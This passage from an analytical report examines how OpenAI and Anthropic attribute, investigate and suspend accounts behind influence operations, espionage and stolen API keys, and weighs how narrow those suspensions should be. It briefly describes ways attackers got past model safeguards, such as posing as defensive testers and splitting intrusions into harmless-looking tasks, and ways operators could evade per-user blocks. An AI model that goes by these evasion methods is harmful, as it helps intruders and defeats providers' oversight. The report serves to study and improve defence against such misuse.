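| Very likely (British: highly likely) | 80–95% | 80–90% | OpenAI, on accounts from Russia |
| Consistent with | Not on the scale | Not on the scale | OpenAI, on techniques resembling a North Korean group's |
| Potentially associated with | Not on the scale | Not on the scale | OpenAI, on accounts and North Korean groups |
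| High confidence | A separate rating of the evidence | A separate rating of the evidence | Anthropic, on two groups of accounts with one actor |

OpenAI does not define terms such as "likely" in any of these reports, and Anthropic does not define its own terms in its September 2026 report. Readers can't assume that OpenAI's "likely" means at least 55%, or that two investigators at the same company mean the same thing by it.

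"Consistent with" means only that the evidence does not contradict an explanation, so its value depends on how many other explanations fit equally well. "Potentially associated with" is a weaker claim still. In the North Korean case, OpenAI called some accounts "potentially related" to an actor that an unnamed "credible source" had linked to a known group. That was more than enough to describe a lead, but it would be weak support for accusing a government. The accounts' work on intrusion tools gave OpenAI a separate reason to ban them.

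Anthropic's confidence ratings of low, medium and high resemble the American ratings of low, moderate and high. But the American standard separates confidence, which describes the quality of the sources and reasoning, from likelihood, which is the chance that the claim is true. It bars analysts from combining the two in one sentence because readers easily mistake "high confidence" for high probability. Anthropic usually gives only the confidence rating.

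Headings and opening lines also tend to leave out hedges. OpenAI's June text has "likely originated in China", but its headings label both operations "PRC-origin". The August post opens with accounts "originating in Russia" and adds "very likely" further down. Both "PRC-origin" and "originating in Russia" describe where the users were, which is a narrower claim than saying a government directed them.

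### Two campaigns about American technology

In the case OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", users prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese to write English comments in the voices of Americans, complaining that data centres were raising household electricity bills. X accounts that OpenAI judged likely inauthentic posted the comments with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI calls the debate over data centres legitimate, but posing as Americans and using ChatGPT from China, which OpenAI does not allow, justified the bans.

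The users also had ChatGPT draft and polish work reports. One report explained how to give Facebook accounts believable daily lives, keep backup accounts and stop Facebook from noticing the coordination. OpenAI concluded that the users were likely part of a social media team, at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial government clients. This conclusion combines three claims. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be only 51%, just below the American range for "likely". OpenAI may have meant "likely" to cover the whole statement, but it did not define the word, so outsiders cannot tell. It also did not name the company or explain the basis for its judgement about the users. It did not give the number of accounts or say what linked them beyond their language, VPNs and common purpose.

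The users in "Tech and Tariffs" generated comments and cartoons that criticised American tariffs and technology policy. They also asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, in terms that OpenAI associated with China's public security system. One user called the accounts it ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI judged that the users were likely supporting activity in line with the Chinese Communist Party's interests. It banned the accounts even though it could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

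OpenAI judged that the accounts carrying the "Tech and Tariffs" material were likely part of the same network as a second set of X accounts, which had been claiming that ChatGPT user data was compromised. OpenAI calls that claim entirely false. None of the accounts in the second set appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly reposted and interacted with the first set. On one occasion, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it all dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X suspended them on its own initiative. A commercial amplification service working for two customers could leave much the same traces, so the evidence doesn't seem to support a conclusion stronger than "likely".

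OpenAI was more cautious about a link to "Nine-emdash Line", an older operation it had described in October 2025. An X account that posted one of the "Tech and Tariffs" cartoons had also posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from the earlier operation had shared. OpenAI said this overlap was not enough to prove a connection, but that it reinforced the impression of a wider Chinese effort. The caution was right, because anyone can save and repost an image. It also didn't hinder enforcement, since the current accounts' own activity gave OpenAI grounds to act against them.

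OpenAI has a stake in both stories, because it depends on new data centres and the false claims about user data were aimed at its reputation. This is a reason to want someone else to check some of its evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

### The International Burke Institute

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI published a case that drew a public denial. The company had banned accounts whose users wrote in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. The users mostly produced posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an expert community in Israel and publishes an index of national "sovereignty" that favours Russia.

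ChatGPT had not written the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI reviewed 36 of them and found that 34 (94%) were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. OpenAI does not explain how it chose the 36, so that share may not hold for the whole site, but copying on that scale is hard to explain as carelessness. Another article called Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the article was probably machine-translated from a Slavic original.

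These findings show that the institute misrepresented its work, but they don't establish who runs it. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, Fortune) reports that the institute rejected the charge, arguing that third parties' use of its name or publications is no evidence of cooperation or funding. That is true in general, since anyone can promote an organisation without its knowledge. It is a weaker answer to OpenAI's report that replies generated by the banned users appeared on Substack under the institute's own account. An impostor could have opened that account, but OpenAI treats it as genuine without explaining how it knows.

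A handful of real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how they, the institute and the users in Russia were related. Its evidence supports the claim that people who were very likely in Russia covertly promoted the institute, but does not fully support its description of the institute as the apparent "core" of the operation.

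Outsiders could check part of this case without access to ChatGPT's logs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reached Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor whom the site listed as an expert, and she denied any association with it. He found that the list also included scholars who had died before the institute existed. By then, the site had corrected the author of one article that OpenAI had singled out. His report overstates one of OpenAI's findings. It says all 34 articles were misattributed, whereas OpenAI had said that they were copied and that only some were misattributed.

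### The espionage case of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that used the coding tool Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few. The users claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It published the case on 13 November. The next day it corrected the attack's reported speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

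In its summary post, Anthropic attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report, published alongside the post, calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored without stating a confidence level. Neither document gives reasons for the attribution. By September 2026, Anthropic was referring to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" and did not explain the softer wording.

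Security researchers objected that the report gave them nothing to verify. Threat reports normally include indicators of compromise, such as domain names, network addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, which let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a specialist known as djnn who found no indicators in the report and said little of it was verifiable. The Stack contrasted it with the security firm Volexity's report on another suspected Chinese group, published a month earlier, which did include indicators. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported the same complaint from the researcher Kevin Beaumont. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but wanted prompts, code samples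 and failures that defenders could learn from.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to organisations it had sharing agreements with, but had chosen not to publish them. He also gave some of the missing reasons for naming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors, and its targets matched what he took to be the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The users worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

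The working hours prove little by themselves, since China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. The holiday narrows the possibilities somewhat. Overlapping infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot examine it without the indicators. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own tool than to use an American company's closely watched model. She suspected that the group wanted to be seen, and did not conclude that Anthropic had named the wrong country.

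These objections do not undermine the bans, because Anthropic could see its model attacking other organisations' networks, and that was reason enough to close the accounts, whoever held them. The missing evidence does weaken the public claim about China, and it made the report less useful to people defending networks.

### How much outsiders can check

The complaint that outsiders must take the provider's word fits the November 2025 report well, but not every case. In February 2025, OpenAI submitted web addresses from its North Korean investigation to a public scanning service, and several security companies now detect the malicious files found at those addresses.

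Anthropic's later reports disclose more. For a network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic published domains, a network address, app package names and ten brand names. For LKM, it listed a sample of the fake news sites with their paired X accounts, and the identifier of the hosting deployment the sites shared. It also published indicators for GTG-20006, a Russian espionage case. A researcher can use these details to look up who registered a domain, compare publication times or test whether two sites share a host, and may find that Anthropic made a mistake.

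The amount of detail disclosed varies by case. For some of the Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic lists the actor's priorities, types of target and document templates as indicators. These might help another provider recognise similar prompts, but they give an outsider nothing to look up. The biology cases leave out the countries and the research institutions. Posts can also disappear when a platform suspends the accounts that published them, leaving only the provider's screenshots.

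Even the fullest list covers only the public side of an operation. Anyone can confirm that LKM's sites belong together, but only Anthropic can see that a Claude account wrote for them. Outside evidence can sometimes support a provider's claims. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product much like one that Anthropic later found a user building. Anthropic linked that user to the same vendor. The similarity makes the link more plausible, though a competitor could have built something similar.

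The gap is widest for accounts that a provider bans only because of a link. The report gives only a number for the eight accounts that the Russian drone team used for ordinary work, with no indicators and no description of what connected them to the ninth. If one of them belonged to a colleague who knew nothing about the drones, nobody outside Anthropic could tell from what it published.

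## Choosing which accounts to suspend, and when

A provider that has enough evidence to act still has to decide how much access to remove. It can block one end user of an operator's product, or suspend one account, a whole organisation or every account in a cluster. A sensible rule is to start with the narrowest restriction likely to stop the misuse, and widen it only if the misuse continues.

The best measure of how broad a suspension is is the number of innocent people who lose access, not the number of accounts closed. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The person's program requested 15 headlines and three stories at a time, and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. That is about 100 batches, or three to four per account, so a provider that looked at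 each account alone might have missed the operation. If it had banned only one account, the person would still have had 28. The ban on all 29 affected only that person, whereas closing one operator's account can affect thousands of people.

Some misuse is visible only when many accounts are compared. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. A typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Suspending only some of those accounts would do little to stop the misuse.

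The narrowest effective suspension can also cover a whole organisation, if the organisation is responsible for the misuse. In the case of LKM, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, Anthropic banned the organisation as well as the account. Such a ban may still affect innocent people. Anthropic says that in two of its influence operation cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside ordinary commercial work, so some employees may have used Claude only for the commercial work.

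The rule is hardest to apply to operators, where a narrow cut depends on telling one end user from another.

### OpenAI's rules for API customers

OpenAI tries to solve this problem with safety identifiers. Its *Safety best practices* advises operators to create one by hashing each end user's username or email address, which uses a formula to turn it into a code. For visitors who try a product without logging in, the operator can send a session ID, which identifies a single visit.

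What happens next depends on the kind of activity OpenAI detects and, for cybersecurity, on whether the operator uses identifiers:

| What OpenAI detects | Who may be affected | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A possible violation by one end user | That user, whose answer arrives late or not at all | One request |
| A high-confidence violation by one end user | That user's identifier | Indefinitely, since OpenAI cannot currently unblock it |
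| High-risk requests that continue after a warning | The whole organisation, which loses GPT-5 | No end date given |
| Suspicious cyber activity, with identifiers | The end user concerned | Temporary, apparently seven days |
| Suspicious cyber activity, without identifiers | The whole organisation | Temporary, apparently seven days |

The mildest step affects streaming, in which an answer appears piece by piece as the model writes it. OpenAI may hold the answer back while it runs more checks, and the user sees it only if it passes. OpenAI suggests that operators show a loading symbol while the user waits, so a legitimate user may notice only that the product is slow.

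A high-confidence violation has much harsher consequences, since every later GPT-5 request with that identifier fails. An operator that thinks the block is a mistake could get around it by giving the person a new identifier, but OpenAI has no obvious way to tell this apart from an operator letting an abuser back in. These restrictions currently cover suspicious biological and chemical activity, though OpenAI may change the criteria.

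OpenAI has separate rules for models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. Under *Cybersecurity checks*, it can temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes a threshold, and API requests then return an error. If the operator supplies user identifiers, OpenAI may revoke access for the affected user alone, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings only for individual users, although wrongly suspending an organisation does far more damage. A customer who needs access back before the seven-day suspension ends can contact support.

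OpenAI does not keep content from customers who have an arrangement called zero data retention. For these customers, it also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI does not say why, but a provider that keeps no history has less to review later.

OpenAI does not explain why a block for biology is permanent and a revocation for cybersecurity is temporary. One plausible reason is the number of legitimate users who set off the cyber monitors. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these monitors and may occasionally flag security research or defensive work.

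The arrangement relies on the operator's honesty. A dishonest operator could attach a new identifier to every request, so that no end user built up a history. Because the identifiers are hashed, OpenAI could not simply check them against a list of customers. It could look for identifiers that appear only once, although a product with many casual visitors would produce the same pattern.

Resellers make this harder, since their customers may have nothing in common except wanting access. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require the company's prior approval for any service that lets third parties use its models directly, but not for an ordinary product with a model inside it, such as the parcel assistant. The approval requirement lets OpenAI ask, before any customer causes trouble, how a reseller tells its customers apart.

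### What Anthropic and Google document

Anthropic's warnings and commercial terms apply to an operator's whole account. Its API has an optional field for a coded user ID, which Anthropic may use to detect abuse, but its guidance on warnings and appeals does not describe blocking one end user while the operator keeps access.

In the Claude app, Anthropic can put an organisation on hold for unusual activity while a member's own account remains in good standing. The member can still log in and see which organisation is affected. This protects someone who belongs to two organisations, but it doesn't help a company when only some of its employees did something wrong.

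According to a clause that ConductAtlas quotes, Google may end a user's access to its generative AI services for breaking its policies and, in severe or repeated cases, may close the user's Google Account. Many people keep their email, photographs and documents in that account. Once Google has ended someone's AI access, closing the account would do little more to stop misuse of a model, so it is hard to justify unless the person also uses those other services for the misuse.

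Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), administrators of ChatGPT business workspaces may be able to suspend individual members. If only one employee is misusing the service, a provider can ask the administrator to remove that person and act against the company only if the administrator refuses or is involved. This takes longer and may alert the employee, so it suits spam better than an intrusion in progress.

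### Five abusers among 20,000 users

Suppose the operator behind the parcel assistant has 20,000 end users, five of whom use it to write phishing messages. If the operator sends a separate identifier for each user, the provider can block only those five. Without identifiers, the provider can stop all five only by cutting off everyone, including 19,995 innocent people.

The result also depends on what each identifier stands for. Suppose the operator serves 200 online shops with 100 shoppers each, and sends a code for each shop instead of each shopper. If the five abusers use five different shops, blocking those codes cuts off 500 people. Blocking a session ID affects nobody else, but the ID expires when the visit ends.

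| What the provider blocks | People cut off | Innocent people cut off | When an abuser can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole organisation | 20,000 | 19,995 | When the operator regains access |
| Five shops' identifiers | 500 | 495 | On using another shop |
| Five personal identifiers | 5 | 0 | On opening a new account |
| Five session IDs | 5 | 0 | On the next visit |

These figures assume that the provider identifies all five correctly. If it also wrongly blocked one in 10,000 legitimate users, about two would lose access, still far fewer than 19,995. But an irreversible block could be worse for those two than a temporary suspension of the whole organisation.

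Now suppose the operator lets anyone register with just an email address. The provider takes three days to recognise and block an abuser, who opens a new account the same day. Over 30 days, each of the five abusers uses ten identifiers. The provider blocks all 50, but the phishing continues every day. The provider's records make it look as if one careless business has 50 abusive customers, when the same five people keep returning.

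Better registration checks could keep blocked abusers out for longer. OpenAI advises operators to make users log in, and says that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. If an abuser was active for three days before each block and such a check then kept them out for ten, they would be active 23% of the time. The provider could then keep suspending only a narrow set of accounts while it improved its detection.

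If the operator does nothing, the provider will eventually have to choose between tolerating the phishing and suspending the whole organisation. The 19,995 other users are no more to blame than before, but the narrower suspension has failed and the operator has had a chance to fix the problem. Whether phishing is serious enough to justify suspending everyone depends on the comparison of harms above.

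An honest operator may need more time to act on a warning. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer with thousands of users reported a warning about the whole account. The developer planned to screen inputs and ban repeat offenders, but thought this might take more than 14 days. OpenAI now usually allows seven. Another forum member suggested sending the field that OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* describes as the predecessor of today's identifiers. It is much easier to set up identifiers in advance than to add them under a deadline.

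A provider could also take a step between blocking one user and closing the account, such as asking the operator to switch off anonymous access or withdrawing only the model that the abusers want. OpenAI's GPT-5 rule resembles the second option, since the organisation loses GPT-5 but could in principle run its parcel assistant on another model. OpenAI also reserves the right to block the entire account.

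### Companies that lost all their accounts

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American company whose app handles international transfers and prepaid cards. According to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*, Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X that the suspensions had cut people off from a basic work tool, their integrations and their conversation histories. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but switching would not have restored the histories or the processes it had built around Claude.

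The text of Anthropic's notice comes from a screenshot Molina posted. According to the notice, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, automated systems had detected a "high volume of signals" of policy violations and staff had reviewed them. Anthropic did not tell Belo which rule it had broken. Anthropic restored access more than 15 hours after Molina's first post and apologised for the inconvenience in an email, which Molina also posted.

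Molina described the case as a "false positive", but Anthropic isn't known to have done so. The signals may have been wrong altogether, in which case the human review failed to catch the error. Or they may have been right about one employee, and the mistake was to suspend the other 60 or so. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the two errors call for different remedies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic restored the accounts on its own initiative or because of the bad publicity.

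The evidence for a second lockout comes entirely from an anonymous employee. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, which the employee wrote under the name alpinisme, says that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke to find their Claude accounts suspended. Each received an individual email, so the employee at first looked for something they had personally done wrong. A day and a half later, the company was still waiting for a reply. Raw Signal quotes a Reddit post with almost identical wording that puts the number at about 110. The two posts probably describe the same event, and the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on either figure.

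The employee also claimed that the company's separate API account kept working and that the company received a renewal bill for it, while its administrators could no longer see usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. If that is accurate, anyone misusing the company's API keys could have continued without being seen by the people best placed to notice. A provider that suspends an organisation should decide explicitly whether the suspension covers its API keys, and leave at least one administrator able to inspect usage and revoke the keys.

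OpenAI's customers have made similar complaints, with even less evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collects unverified reports from November, including some about shared team accounts. These complaints don't establish how often providers wrongly lock out companies, because a business that deserved its suspension has little reason to publicise it.

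OpenAI also decided to cut off a whole company, the coding tool Cursor, but did not accuse its users of misuse. After SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's direct access on 12 November. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, citing its experience with Elon Musk's other companies. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice that their contract allowed, and developers could still connect their own OpenAI keys. Belo, whose accounts Anthropic suspended on suspicion of actual violations, had no such time to prepare. Urgency can justify that difference only if the provider had reason to think that waiting would cause harm.

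### When the account holder is a victim

An API key is a secret code that lets software use a customer's account, and anyone who obtains it can send requests at the customer's expense. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes thieves who resell keys, run attacks with them and disguise their activity as the owners'. Customers accidentally left many of these keys in public code, mobile apps or websites.

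In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, took a target's AI keys from the target's software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks against other organisations, compromising a French retail chain, probing an identity platform and continuing to attack a nonprofit they had already breached. Anthropic does not explain why the key worked for so long or who disabled it. Because the key was stolen from a vendor, its owner might have searched its own systems and found nothing wrong.

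When a provider revokes an API key, the customer keeps its account, data and contract, and can create a new key. When a provider suspends the customer, it treats the customer as the source of the misuse and blocks the whole account. Both can interrupt the customer's product, since software that relies on the old key will fail until someone replaces it, but only suspension prevents the customer from replacing it.

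The difference between suspending an account and revoking its keys is greatest during an attack. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its keys, then used them to continue attacking the vendor. Suspending the vendor's account would have penalized the victim and might have removed tools its staff needed to respond. Revoking the keys would have stopped the group from using them while leaving the account open.

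Revoking stolen credentials can also fail. Anthropic found criminals distributing fake versions of AI tools, including Claude Code, that collected credentials from a victim's computer. When the victim reset a stolen key or session, the software could steal the new one too. The ShinyHunters affiliates also created new credentials inside victims' systems to keep their access after a reset. In such cases, the provider may have to pause the account until the customer has cleaned its machines. The provider should tell the customer that it is being treated as a victim, and agree with it on what will end the pause.

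A provider also has to decide whether the key was really stolen, since a customer who misused the service could falsely claim theft. Theft is likely if the company's normal traffic continues alongside requests from a new location, in another language and for an unrelated purpose. It is less likely if the attacks use the company's own files and stop when its staff go home. The evidence can stay ambiguous for a long time. The French-speaking hacktivist kept a campaign going for a month by hiding among the key owners' own requests.

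Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, it accused ten unnamed people of using stolen customer keys to get around the service's safeguards and create harmful images. The following month it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The lawsuit targeted people who built the tools, resold the access or used it, not the customers whose keys they had taken. Legal action like this is too slow to stop an attack, so it can only supplement revocation.

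### Banning at once or watching first

Suppose a provider has found three accounts that look like part of a larger cluster. If it bans them immediately, it stops what they are doing, but the actor learns that the provider has noticed and can change habits before the provider finds the other accounts. If it watches them for a week, they may lead it to twenty more, but the harm the three accounts do that week happens with the provider's knowledge.

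For computer intrusion, a week is usually too long to watch an account before suspending it. Anthropic describes a breach at a software company in which the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another breach, they used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days, so a provider that watched for a week might not have acted until the campaign was over.

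Influence operations generally leave more time to investigate before suspending accounts. Anthropic often sees them while the actor is still planning the campaign or creating its fake accounts, and most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. In the Bangladeshi case, watching for a few more days would probably have allowed a few more batches of headlines but improved the chance of finding all 29 accounts. Waiting is riskier before an election, or when an actor is compiling dossiers on dissidents, because a single document may cause the harm.

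Providers can limit the harm an account does while they monitor it. They can leave it open but restrict its most dangerous capabilities, though a skilled actor may notice the change. They can also warn likely victims before the ban. Investigators should still set a deadline for the ban and name the events that would trigger it immediately, such as access to a live system. Otherwise, each time they find a new account, they have a reason to delay the ban and look for another.

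A provider can also suspend an account temporarily, which stops the harm before anyone has reached a final judgement. OpenAI's cyber safeguards, for example, can limit access while the company reviews the activity. But a suspension alerts the actor, as a warning does. Seven days' notice helps an honest operator with a troublesome customer, but an intruder could use that time to finish stealing data. It therefore makes sense to warn an operator about its end users and to ban an actor without warning.

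Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a rule for how long investigators may watch an account before suspending it. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them while it spent ten days mapping the operation. For intrusions, that seems better than waiting to ban every account at once, because each ban reduces the attacker's capacity. In a propaganda case, it may be worth waiting to ban all the accounts together.

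The dates in the LKM case suggest a longer interval. Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, the day of the near-simultaneous articles. Its report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, which implies a gap of at least eleven weeks. Anthropic says it acted early, before the network built a genuine audience, although the sites published at least 8,913 articles in all. Investigators may have been watching the network deliberately or working slowly, or they may have noticed the September pattern only in hindsight. Anthropic doesn't say when it opened the case or imposed the ban, so outsiders can't tell how many of those articles an earlier ban would have prevented.

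## Three disruptions from first lead to ban

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic described cases of all three main kinds of organised misuse. OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian front organisation in Latin America and a scam centre in Cambodia, while Anthropic disrupted an espionage group that attacked governments in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The cases differ in how much the provider could learn from its own logs and how much it had to check elsewhere.

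### Dark Clark, a Russian front in Latin America

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations that hid behind invented people and organisations. The users behind the Russian operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of their work also seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person whom the users presented as the head of a think tank called the Social Research Center.

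Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the users wrote mainly in Russian and connected through VPNs, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Her article doesn't mention what first drew OpenAI's attention to them, and neither does CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

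OpenAI found that the users of these accounts mostly had ChatGPT write reports on their work for an unidentified superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

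One reason for this odd division of labour is that the Social Research Center hired local people, who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. The centre presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on the region's relations with India. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* puts its output at more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The users therefore hardly needed a model to write articles for the centre, but they still had to report progress to their superiors.

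Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thought the Russians wanted a shortcut, like many people who use AI at work. He added that the shortcut helped get them caught, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR published by KJZZ.

In the paperwork, the users discussed salaries, hiring and firing, from which OpenAI concluded that they probably controlled the Social Research Center rather than merely working for it or watching it. This detail comes from *OpenAI*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that draws on NBC News. An outsider could hardly have reached the same conclusion from the centre's website. Copied articles had exposed the International Burke Institute, but the centre's site carried genuine interviews by real researchers.

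The same reports are much weaker evidence of what the operation achieved, because they were written to impress someone. In some conversations, the users asked ChatGPT to help find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI therefore compared the users' claims with public records and could not corroborate all of them.

The users reported that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a drive for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The users said some schools complied and sent back photographs.

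The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

The school event, the coverage and the politician's reaction are all public. It is less certain that the Russian users caused them, because the claim comes from the users themselves, who were looking for other people's work to take credit for. An investigator could settle the matter with evidence the users could not have copied from the news, such as a draft of the email from before the event, but neither CNA nor KJZZ mentions one.

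In March a TikTok video spread the false claim that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The users also made and distributed fake recordings of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. 24 Chasa places this consul in Ecuador, while Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* refers to an honorary consul in Panama.

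During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the group circulated another fake recording, in which an employee of the state water company supposedly said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim. A rumour like this can cause harm within hours, long before an investigator has read enough of an account's history to act.

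OpenAI did not name the organisation behind Dark Clark, but it pointed to a possible connection with Politology, also known as La Compania, an influence network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The users asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for two stunts that others had linked to Politology: a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against him in Buenos Aires.

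Both clues could be explained without Politology's involvement. A rival contractor might study the network closely, and people who habitually claim others' successes might claim Politology's. Lautman notes that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations. She also describes a July investigation by the research group INPACT, which found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic. INPACT did not establish any connection to Dark Clark. A provider, unlike outsiders, could check such invoices against its own billing records.

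OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts but did not disclose how many, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban affected a whole department or only a few people.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates misuse at OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

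An operation in Category 1 stays on one platform and never spreads beyond the community where it started. OpenAI put the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts in this category. An operation in Category 2 either posts on several platforms without real people spreading its content, or spreads between communities on just one platform. Maginative's *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Influence Operation That Used ChatGPT* gives a 2024 example, an Iranian operation that wrote about Gaza and American election candidates, among other subjects, and drew few responses.

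Category 3 means the material spreads among real users on several platforms. OpenAI placed the Burke Institute's promoters at the lower end of this category, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. An operation reaches Category 4 when media outside social networks carry its material, and Category 5 when politicians, celebrities or other prominent people take it up. It reaches Category 6 when it leads to a policy response, some other concrete action or a call for violence.

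Dark Clark qualified for Category 5 because politicians appeared to have commented publicly as a result of it. It was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. The proposed entry ban came close to Category 6, but it was only a suggestion from one Polish member of parliament, not a policy.

The scale measures reach, so a high rating doesn't mean many people believed the message. A government's denial can count as evidence of spread even if it convinces everyone that the story was false. A single remark by a prominent person can also raise an operation's rating by one category. The scale is practical because investigators can look for a news report or a politician's statement more easily than they can measure changes in opinion.

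The rating also applies to the whole campaign, including the parts that did not involve AI. If the users' account is true, the Peruvian hoax required a fake email address and schools that trusted it, and ChatGPT's known role was to help write it up afterwards. A reader who took "Category 5" as a measure of the harm done by OpenAI's models would badly overestimate that harm, and would also overestimate what the ban achieved.

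OpenAI rated its own case on a scale that one of its investigators had designed. The rating depends equally on the public events and on their link to the banned accounts, and outsiders can check only the events.

### Bogus Bylines and its invented journalists

ChatGPT played a larger part in the public output of "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation with the seven invented journalists, which OpenAI disclosed on the same day. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails pitching them to editors. They also used it to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

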